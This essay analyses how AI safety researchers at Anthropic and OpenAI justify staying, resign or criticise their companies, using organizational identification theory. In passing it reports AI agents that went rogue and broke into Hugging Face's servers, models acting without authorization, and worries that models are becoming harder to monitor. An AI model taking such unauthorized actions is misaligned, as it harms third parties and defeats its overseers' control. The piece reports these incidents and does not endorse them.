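| Compare the company with worse rivals | Carlsmith imagining the industry without Anthropic | Domination by the positive side |
| Set conditions for quitting | Carlsmith on his freedom to write | Compromise |
| Dissent openly while staying | Achiam on the subpoenas | Holism |

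These matches assume that the speaker is ambivalent, which a public statement can't establish. Each practice also has an ordinary explanation.

A disclaimer lets an employee voice worries on X as a private citizen. Zeteo mocked Wang for claiming a personal capacity while naming two employers in the same post, but the disclaimer only means that the company did not approve the words. An employer may also require one. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic in advance that he needs its approval to publish writing specifically about his work there, but can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. *Pacing the Frontier* puts all of its personal comments under one disclaimer, including those from chief scientists such as Schulman, so a disclaimer is no better than a signature as a measure of someone's distance from their company.

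Marks identifies with a task when he explains why he stays. He writes that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. Someone who thinks this way can be proud of the work whatever she thinks of the product launches. If she separates the two so that she can stop thinking about the launches, she is splitting, but she may simply have judged both correctly.

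Comparing the company with its rivals strengthens a researcher's positive feelings about it without weakening the negative ones. Tajfel and Turner would expect members of any group to make this kind of comparison. It may be accurate, but it sets a low standard, because the most careful company in the industry can still be too reckless to work for. Carlsmith acknowledges this, saying that he is more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would be joining some of its competitors, but that Anthropic is not immune to the pressures that affect them.

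Setting a condition for quitting gives weight to both sides of a researcher's ambivalence, since it commits them to staying for now and to leaving under specified circumstances. Some of the alumni in Eury's study withheld support until Penn State met their conditions, whereas Carlsmith will work for Anthropic until it breaks one of his. He says that if he couldn't write as much as he wants to, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see Anthropic's shares lose value.

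Readers can check some of his conditions, such as whether he keeps publishing. But he also aims to leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and only he can decide that. He does not name anything Anthropic might do that would make him resign, and one reader asked him when it would be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. He thinks he would most likely leave because he had found something better to do, in which case he might leave without turning against the company.

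Open dissent is closest to holism when the speaker affirms both the attachment and the criticism at once, as Achiam did. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues illustrated holism with consultants who assessed their own employers, and Hubinger has described a similar role. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he asked readers what Anthropic should do differently and said that identifying the company's mistakes was a core responsibility of its Alignment Stress-Testing team. He added that readers could tell him Anthropic should shut down, but that he had heard that before.

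Criticism from members of a team that exists to find mistakes need not come from ambivalence. They may feel no more divided than a newspaper's fact-checkers do.

The framework suggests that people need freedom to act in order to respond with compromise or holism. Hubinger, Marks and Achiam fit that idea, since all three led teams or functions. But reporters look for people with impressive titles, and a junior researcher who copes by trying not to think about the problem will not post about it, so public statements are bound to make avoidance look rarer than it is.

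### Pressure on company policy

If staff can change what a company does by staying, divided feelings aren't needed to explain why they stay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers has extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other leading companies.

Her clearest examples come from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, had planned to donate another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, but dropped the plan after some researchers publicly criticized the group. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

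These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. Competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep the best people. Because researchers can leave easily, executives may listen to their complaints whether they are loyal, torn or hostile. Hirschman, by contrast, thought that being able to leave easily made people less likely to stay and complain.

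It is harder to tell how much of the change the researchers caused. Those who told Curi about their influence have reason to overestimate it. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. Sources close to the companies pointed to political backlash and safety incidents, which would have pushed executives the same way without the staff. Once some regulation looked inevitable, companies also had a commercial reason to help write it.

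A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. This gives the researchers' account some support, because the source disliked the result and had no reason to flatter them. But the source may have found it easier to blame the researchers than to accept that OpenAI's executives had changed their minds. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

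The examples are also mostly about donations, legislation and government contracts. Researchers who fear extinction presumably care more about whether their company trains the next model, and the companies' record on that is mixed. Nolan reports that, partly because of growing concern, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the staff statement, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

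Most safety researchers lack the bargaining power of the scientists Curi describes. Someone two years into a first job can join a letter, but executives are unlikely to change a policy to keep her. Everyone also faces limits. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Influence from inside, or rationalization?

Researchers who stay usually say they can do more good inside the companies. Critics in the safety community suspect that some of them are rationalizing what they already wanted to do.

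The argument that staying gives researchers influence can rest on their access to company leaders, even if they win no public fights. Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for an audience inside Anthropic about a month before he published a version of it. He thanks Kaplan and Olah, two of the company's founders, among those who gave him comments or discussed it with him. An outside critic could publish the same arguments but would be unlikely to get two founders to discuss them. This access doesn't guarantee influence, since founders may read a document carefully and still change nothing.

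Several readers who replied to Hubinger's request on LessWrong doubted how far such access reaches. One praised the stress-testing team's work but suspected that it would not challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. Another thought that a workplace influences people in ways that are hard to notice or avoid, even when they are sincerely trying to do what matters for safety, and said the issue was not whether people trusted Amodei. If this reader is right, employees could feel no conflict and still become less able to see the company's mistakes.

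A blunter comment on Carlsmith's essay said it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to justify a job he knew deep down was wrong. Someone else replied that Carlsmith just weighed the arguments differently. The first comment had 16 disagree votes and 3 agree votes when its writer mentioned the count, but readers who objected to the accusation may still have shared some of the doubts about the job.

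The commenter also made a more specific criticism, that Carlsmith had not considered working against companies like Anthropic, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. This is only partly fair. Carlsmith discusses the view that people should try to restrain AI development from outside the companies, and replies that safety research is also necessary and that companies can do some of the restraining. But the case for any job depends heavily on the alternatives, and readers cannot judge his because he says he is leaving out the details of what else he might have done.

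The argument about rivals deserves the most suspicion because staff at every company can use it to conclude that theirs is the one that has to stay in the race, and they can't all be right. A reader replying to Hubinger argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded largely because their founders worried about someone else reaching powerful AI first. Carlsmith accepts that only the likelihood of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it, and that people often use this argument badly.

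Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, contrasts Coxon, who decided that this reasoning was not good enough to keep working under, with Hubinger, who decided that it was. But Hubinger's post doesn't give his reasons for staying, so Stanciuc had to supply them. The comparison does show that two people can hold similar views of the danger and make opposite decisions, so fear of extinction alone does not explain why someone stays or leaves.

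Money is the most obvious motive for rationalizing. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so employees who own shares could lose a lot by leaving early or damaging the company. Zeteo asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really burn their equity once the shares were on sale. Nobody has offered Thomas the trade he described, and people are poor at predicting what they would do in situations they have only imagined. Critics quoted by VandeHei and Allen instead suspect that warnings of extinction are hype meant to raise valuations. If both suspicions are reasonable, a financial motive could explain either silence or alarm, so it is little help in judging a particular statement.

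Even someone who is rationalizing can be right to stay. Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, might keep her job because she likes the pay, tell herself that she is there to make the models safer, and actually make them safer. Her motives matter more for predicting what she will do when the facts change than for judging whether she is right to stay. If she stays because of her influence, she should become less willing to stay each time the company overrules her on something important, but if she is rationalizing, she will find a new reason to stay.

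## What researchers say when they leave

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before. He said they were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Disidentification means both feeling separate from an organization and seeing it as a rival or enemy. Coxon sounds as if he has turned against his employer, but people can resign without feeling separate from an organization or seeing it as a rival or enemy.

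### Priorities, values and advertising

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after about three years. He had co-led its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted by paddo). He also wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, so his complaint about computing power fits psychological contract breach, one of Kreiner and Ashforth's predictors of ambivalence.

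Leike's complaints were about the company's leaders. He praised his team and told the other employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture. People don't usually address an enemy's staff as colleagues who share their purpose, even if they want the staff to reform it. His statement therefore fits split identification much better than disidentification.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. In his resignation letter, which Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in society, and in the company, where he said staff constantly face pressure "to set aside what matters most". He wanted work that would let him act on his principles and keep his integrity.

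Sharma made this complaint about himself as well as Anthropic, and he wrote "we" when he described the pressure, so it is hard to read the letter as an attack on an opponent. Chang and colleagues linked poor fit with an organization's values to both weaker identification and disidentification, and Sharma's words fit weaker identification at least as well as disidentification. The passage doesn't mention any decision or executive, so readers can't tell whether he objected to a particular product or to the strain of working at a company in a race.

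Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week and explained in the *New York Times* that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, put that week's departures from the two companies under one headline about researchers "warning of risks". But a person could object to advertising in ChatGPT without fearing extinction, or the reverse, so counting everyone who left that week as part of one revolt would hide differences in why they left.

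### Coxon's case against both companies

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. He was therefore not a safety researcher, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him one. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Employees there must stay six months before their shares vest, so he left with none. The Daily Caller, which paddo cites, says he joined in July, which would make his time there even shorter.

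According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also objected to a private company deciding for everyone to begin the final stage of AI development, which he wrote "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

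Several things Coxon said and did fit disidentification. He wrote that "they" were gambling with "our" lives, which puts him with the public and the companies on the other side. Stanciuc reports that he said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he was not just changing companies. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He was asking them to consider whether they should be doing the work at all, whereas Leike had asked his former colleagues to improve their company.

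The pronouns are weak evidence, though, since someone who has just resigned can hardly keep calling the company "we". The rest of what he said is also milder than the first post suggests. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing ahead. According to Stanciuc, he thought the safety work was not enough to withstand the pressure on it, but he didn't call it fake.

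Coxon was making predictions and criticizing an argument, and did not accuse Anthropic of acting dishonestly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced steps to put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict. Coxon's prediction implies that this promise will fail once keeping it requires a large enough sacrifice, which someone could believe about a company they admire.

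Coxon's picture of the companies also doesn't look like the kind of stereotype Elsbach linked to disidentification. Coxon distinguished between the companies and gave Anthropic's staff credit for understanding the danger. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He may be wrong about that, but people don't usually describe an enemy as frightened and trapped.

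He spent only four months at Anthropic, which also makes it hard to describe him as a loyal insider who turned. That is little time to start defining oneself through a company, and nothing he said in public shows that he did. If he never identified with Anthropic, neither ambivalent identification nor disidentification would apply to him. He had known OpenAI for longer, and he was at least as critical of it.

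Coxon gave up equity by leaving early, which makes his conviction easier to believe. Drake Thomas had only offered to burn his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. That is true of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if warnings of extinction raise valuations, as some critics suspect, or lose if they bring in strict regulation. His sacrifice is still evidence that he was worried about AI, but people who identify with their companies can be just as worried.

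### Amodei's reply

Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed much of what he said before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down. "I believe we owe it to humanity to try," he wrote, according to ABC News. According to paddo, the essay opens with two of Coxon's concerns: AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", and the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

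Amodei and Coxon still disagreed about a temporary ban on improving models and about who should decide. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. paddo saw Amodei's agreement with Coxon as a way to stay in control that "cost nothing and changed nothing".

Coxon, who had just quit, was less ready than one blogger to suspect Amodei of bad faith. In an interview broadcast on the day of Amodei's CNN remark, he called the essay "great" and "very exciting", and described it as a substantial step towards the slowdown he wanted. This is some of the best evidence against reading his departure as disidentification. According to Heider's balance theory, people want to disagree with their enemies, so someone who saw Anthropic as an enemy should have been uncomfortable sharing its chief executive's view on television, and could easily have dismissed the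 essay as public relations.

Coxon may have been tactical, since anyone who wants a slowdown has a reason to praise an executive who moves towards one, whatever they think of him. But a campaigner who praises a company for moving in the right direction is treating it as open to persuasion, and people often don't treat rivals that way.

Amodei also didn't treat Coxon as a traitor, although Tajfel and Turner would expect that in an open conflict between groups. His reasons are hard to judge from outside. More than 100 million people had seen Coxon's first post, and the head of alignment science at Anthropic had said Coxon was correct, so attacking him would have meant attacking current employees too. Amodei had also been expressing similar fears, so he may have meant what he said.

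Coxon's statements therefore fit the first half of the definition, feeling separate, better than the second. He described both companies as dangerous and blamed the danger on the race between them. Distrust of the industry describes his position better than disidentification from Anthropic does.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later, expressed much more attachment to the company than Coxon had. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, they wrote that "OpenAI was much more than a job for us" and that its mission had been "central to our lives". They were "immensely proud to have been part of the team", and they counted the company's work with outside auditors that summer among "our proudest achievements". This comes close to the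 statement "This organization's successes are my successes" on Kreiner and Ashforth's identification scale.

The letter closes with the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of employees posted in November 2023 when they wanted the board to bring back Sam Altman as chief executive. The three used this slogan of loyalty to the company to object to how it had treated them. The activists in Voice of the Faithful similarly reworked familiar Catholic stories to criticize their bishops.

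Each of the three had worked elsewhere in the field, and the letter gives a separate account of each dismissal:

- **Tomek Korbak** had previously worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he studied whether people can still monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was going on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
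- **Jasmine Wang** was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and returned in 2025. She co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing" that the July staff statement made popular. The letter says she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
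- **Mikita Balesni** was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for misaligned behaviour. He was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

They also denied leaking a story to The Information, a news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the story had damaged their own work. They mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo from the board, and said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

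They wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outsiders as they used to. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organizations.

They supported these requests with the leaders' own words, citing Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. They also agreed with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was fragile and getting worse. People who believe in the mission but distrust the executives would be expected to quote the company's promises back to it, and this is a clear example. The letter is not a general rejection of the leadership,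 though. According to the letter, Balesni understood that senior people supported his work.

Balesni was blunter on X. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The phrase "as a corporation" lets him support OpenAI's mission while opposing its commercial interests, a distinction typical of split identification.

The letter and the post differ in tone, which gives a little support to the idea that ambivalence is partly a way of talking to particular audiences. The letter went to people with power over OpenAI's safety policy, who would probably respond better to loyalty, while the post went to the public. But the two statements are compatible, and Balesni wrote one with two colleagues and the other alone, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean he was performing in either.

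The three had been accused of a breach of trust, which also gave them a reason to emphasize their loyalty. Some of the letter's pride may be a defence against that charge. But they had just lost their jobs, and less than a month after Coxon's posts, they could have found a large audience for an attack on the company. Instead, they told former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, and didn't tell anyone to leave.

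### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said it "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires "a high degree of trust". A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside safety organization. OpenAI did not say publicly what each person had done.

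The lack of detail doesn't mean OpenAI has a weak case. Employers often avoid publishing the reasons for a dismissal because of privacy concerns or possible lawsuits, and OpenAI could not easily describe sensitive information without revealing some of it. A company whose models have recently broken into another firm's servers also has good reasons to control who learns about their weaknesses. Safety staff handle more of this information than most employees, so a rule that exempted them would not protect much.

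The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. The letter acknowledges that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders, and that Wang opened an email she was not supposed to see. The dispute is mainly over what they were allowed to do. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says the company was writing some of them as it went along. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential material but no settled rule for an unprecedented investigation. The text and dates of the policies would resolve much of the dispute, as would the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

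Even if the three did break a policy, they had not necessarily turned against OpenAI. They could have been loyal rebels like those Dahling and Gutworth studied. OpenAI might still have been right to dismiss them if they meant well, since a company can reasonably want staff to follow its rules on sensitive information even when they think they know better.

Korbak and Balesni's jobs required them to work with outside researchers and people at other companies, and the letter describes this as part of OpenAI's mission. From the company's point of view, the same conversations disclosed information it has to protect. The case shows how a researcher could feel loyal to both the company and the safety community for years, and discover only during an investigation that the two disagree about what she may tell a friend at a nonprofit.

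OpenAI's response was also harsher than Anthropic's response to Coxon, even though the three had praised OpenAI and Coxon had called Anthropic irresponsible. This is largely because OpenAI had to justify its own decision, while Amodei was answering someone who had left by choice. Still, the people in the most bitter disputes with a company are not necessarily the ones who identify with it least.

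### Fear of the technology as an explanation

Coxon could have decided to leave without any change in how he saw himself. He thought AI might kill everyone, and his job was to make models more capable, which gave him a reason to stop even if he was very attached to the company. Hubinger and Marks hold similar beliefs, but their job is to make that outcome less likely, so they have a reason to stay. The difference in their jobs could therefore explain part of why he left and they didn't.

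Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) raises a common complaint about public resignations, that everyone might have been better off if he had stayed and helped Anthropic with safety from within. This complaint applies more strongly to safety researchers than to Coxon, who worked on pretraining and would have kept adding to the capabilities he was worried about. He might have moved to a safety team, but after four months at the company he probably had little influence over its direction.

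Asking what would satisfy a researcher who left could help separate fear of the technology from opposition to the company. If every company accepted a verified limit on training, someone who had left only because of the danger should lose interest in criticizing Anthropic, while someone who had come to define himself against Anthropic would find something else wrong with it. Coxon welcomed Amodei's essay, which suggests fear of the technology rather than opposition to the company, though the essay was only a proposal.

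Sharma's letter is more openly about the kind of person he wants to be than anything in Coxon's quoted posts, and it is also less hostile. People who leave an employer to protect their integrity are defining who they are, but they can do so without building a self-image around opposing that employer.

### Who speaks, and who gets heard

All of these people wrote for an audience. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo infers that journalists had the story in advance under an embargo, and notes that this is normal for anyone who leaves with a message. Coxon told ABC News that he hadn't really hoped for a big response, but someone can plan for an ordinary news story and still be astonished by 100 million views. The planning does mean that he prepared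 the thread to persuade people, so a phrase like "gambling with our lives" reflects that aim as well as his attitude to Anthropic.

He qualified his views more in interviews. The day after the thread, he told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly" and that he had not seen the company compromise safety. Someone who read only the thread would think him more hostile than someone who also read the interview. When both exist, the interview is probably the better guide, because the interviewer chose the questions.

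Coxon's words also reached far more people than anyone else's. By paddo's count on 13 September, his first post had 169 million views, Leike's resignation about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Coxon's post has 96 percent of the combined total, so most people's idea of how safety researchers leave comes from someone who was never a safety researcher. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. In paddo's view, it spread because senior people who still worked at the companies confirmed it. If so, the post's reach was not due to greater hostility, and it isn't evidence that leavers have become angrier.

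Other people then chose labels for Coxon. The headline of Mills's article calls him a whistleblower, but the article describes no wrongdoing of the kind that Bromley's whistleblowers report. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says he became a notable critic overnight. He therefore had to create what Ebaugh calls an ex-role after millions of strangers had already decided what he was.

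This evidence excludes people who left quietly. It covers seven people who left two companies over about two and a half years (Leike, Sharma, Hitzig, Coxon and the three dismissed researchers). Mills mentions that researchers have also resigned over safety elsewhere, particularly from Google, but none of their statements became as well known. People may leave quietly because they have lost interest in the company, because they still love it and want to protect it, or because they hate it but fear the consequences of speaking out. The seven public statements are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many leavers feel attached, torn or hostile.

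Timing is also a problem because people write these statements within days of leaving, when many of Ebaugh's interviewees felt they belonged nowhere. Someone who is angry at the company that week may stop thinking about it within a year, and someone who writes warmly about it may come to oppose it after learning what it does next.

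## What former staff say and do after leaving

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and was still talking about the company in September 2026, when he spoke to a Senate subcommittee. What he says about OpenAI is more informative than how often he mentions it. People who disidentify should keep talking about their old employer, but anyone who forecasts AI progress for a living, as he now does, has to mention OpenAI.

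### Kokotajlo and the right to criticize OpenAI

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI. He said he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would become more careful as AGI got closer, but gradually stopped trusting its leaders.

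When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement that the company gave to departing staff. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who revealed its terms, wrote in a summary reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that it forbade people to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. She wrote that anyone who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo estimated that his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

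Vox reported that when one departing employee declined to sign an exit agreement and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his shares and instead said it could prevent him from selling them. This could also have cost him a lot, because employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). His signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' shares, though he may not have read them closely. The clause could also have worked without being used, since OpenAI had no need to punish people who signed and kept quiet. OpenAI soon dropped the threat and began releasing former staff from the terms, so Kokotajlo may not have lost his shares.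 But he expected to lose them when he made his decision, which is good evidence of how strongly he felt.

In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argues that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes it. VentureBeat printed the full text, which asks companies to do four things:

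- Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using people's shares to punish such criticism.
- Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization.
- Let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

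Both a loyal employee and an opponent looking for evidence to use against the company could want all of this. Six of the signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Kokotajlo then returned to forecasting with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might come to automate AI research. In one ending the companies race, and in the other they slow down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues listed "experience at OpenAI" among the grounds for the forecast. But they wrote about an invented company because they did not want to single out a real one. They said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything.

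In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. By then he was recommending changes, including much more transparency. OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one of several incidents in which its agents went rogue, and to spend only six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. He also wanted companies to spend less of their computing power on AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of theirs for this, and suggested 10 percent as an example of a lower share.

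These are serious criticisms, but most of them apply to both companies. He also said he would be persuaded that the companies were really slowing down if the trend lines of progress towards automated research bent. Someone who saw OpenAI as an enemy would be less likely to specify how it could satisfy him. His public statements therefore fit distrust of leaders, and of an industry in a race, better than disidentification. However, senators invite witnesses to recommend policy, so he would be unlikely to describe his feelings about a former employer in a five-minute statement.

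### Adler and the former employees' brief

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. He called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), a criticism of every company in the race. His later criticism was more often about OpenAI itself. That October, he argued in the *New York Times* that people should not simply trust OpenAI's claim to have dealt with ChatGPT's risks to users' mental health, and that the company should show its evidence.

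In April 2025, Adler, Kokotajlo and ten other former employees asked a court to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competitor. According to Fortune, the former employees accused OpenAI in the brief of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the motion for them.

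Less than two weeks later, Adler, Kokotajlo and other former employees signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. One signatory, Nisan Stiennon, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2020, said the company might one day build technology "that could get us all killed", according to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. He also credited OpenAI for being controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity.

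People with split identification would be expected to defend an organization's founding structure against its current leaders. But the brief is weaker evidence of split identification than Stiennon's remark, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises. To influence the court, even someone who hated the company would have had to argue that it had betrayed its mission. Stiennon was speaking to the public and could have left out the praise.

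Stiennon's remark also shows why a few years of silence would not prove that someone had de-identified. A person may say nothing about a company until its actions threaten the part of it they care about, as the Penn State scandal did for some alumni.

### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He was not a safety researcher. He quit after almost two years. About three months later, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off (Zarkesh, 2026).

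He still thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that it selects altruistic people, and that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". In his view, good intentions are part of the problem:

1. If Anthropic's staff think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.
2. Keeping it ahead then becomes a reason to compromise on safety, and the company becomes very reluctant to make decisions that could leave it behind.
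3. The case for staying ahead depends on not trusting rivals to lead, so the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially OpenAI and Altman.
4. That distrust makes it harder for the companies to agree to slow down together.

As evidence, he describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. These changes fit his argument, but they would also fit a company that wanted more revenue, or one that had learned that a small lab has little influence. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety.

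Zarkesh thinks the same incentive affects individuals. People whose identities are rooted in altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, so becoming less cynical about rivals "means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". This resembles the favourable comparisons that Tajfel and Turner describe. According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, he had once expected Anthropic to be the adult in the room when AGI arrived. As his opinion of OpenAI improved, that comparison favoured Anthropic less.

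He also changed his opinion of Altman and now calls his earlier attitude "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that he used to be frightened of OpenAI because it seemed careless about some risks, and that while at Anthropic he had described its culture as a "hive mind". He praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, which companies could use to set limits on progress, but admitted that OpenAI might favour this measure because it helps the company compete.

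The wording of Zarkesh's letter can reasonably be described as ambivalent about Anthropic, since he says he had been proud of work that he now suspects did harm. The letter doesn't fit disidentification, because he addresses former colleagues as well-meaning people, hopes the company will use its position well, and wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking. It doesn't fit split identification very well either, because he praises Anthropic's leaders and rejects a central part of its strategy. Still, he keeps his altruism, so one could say he has separated an ideal from the institution where he used to pursue it.

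Much of this change happened after he left, so a resignation letter written in his last week would have missed it. He reports hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in the safety community and in the media, which would average at least two a day. He says they surprised him and strengthened the doubts that had led him to leave. But the conversations could also have biased him. He argues that it is hard to notice your own biases when everyone around you shares them. This applies to his new acquaintances as much as to his old colleagues.

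### Vendrov's memoir of early Anthropic

More than three years after leaving Anthropic, Ivan Vendrov (2026) described his time there in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*. He recalls events between October 2022 and May 2023, when he had a junior role and the company had about 40 people. He chose Anthropic over a two-month contract at OpenAI after a co-founder impressed him by describing conversations with serious people in Washington.

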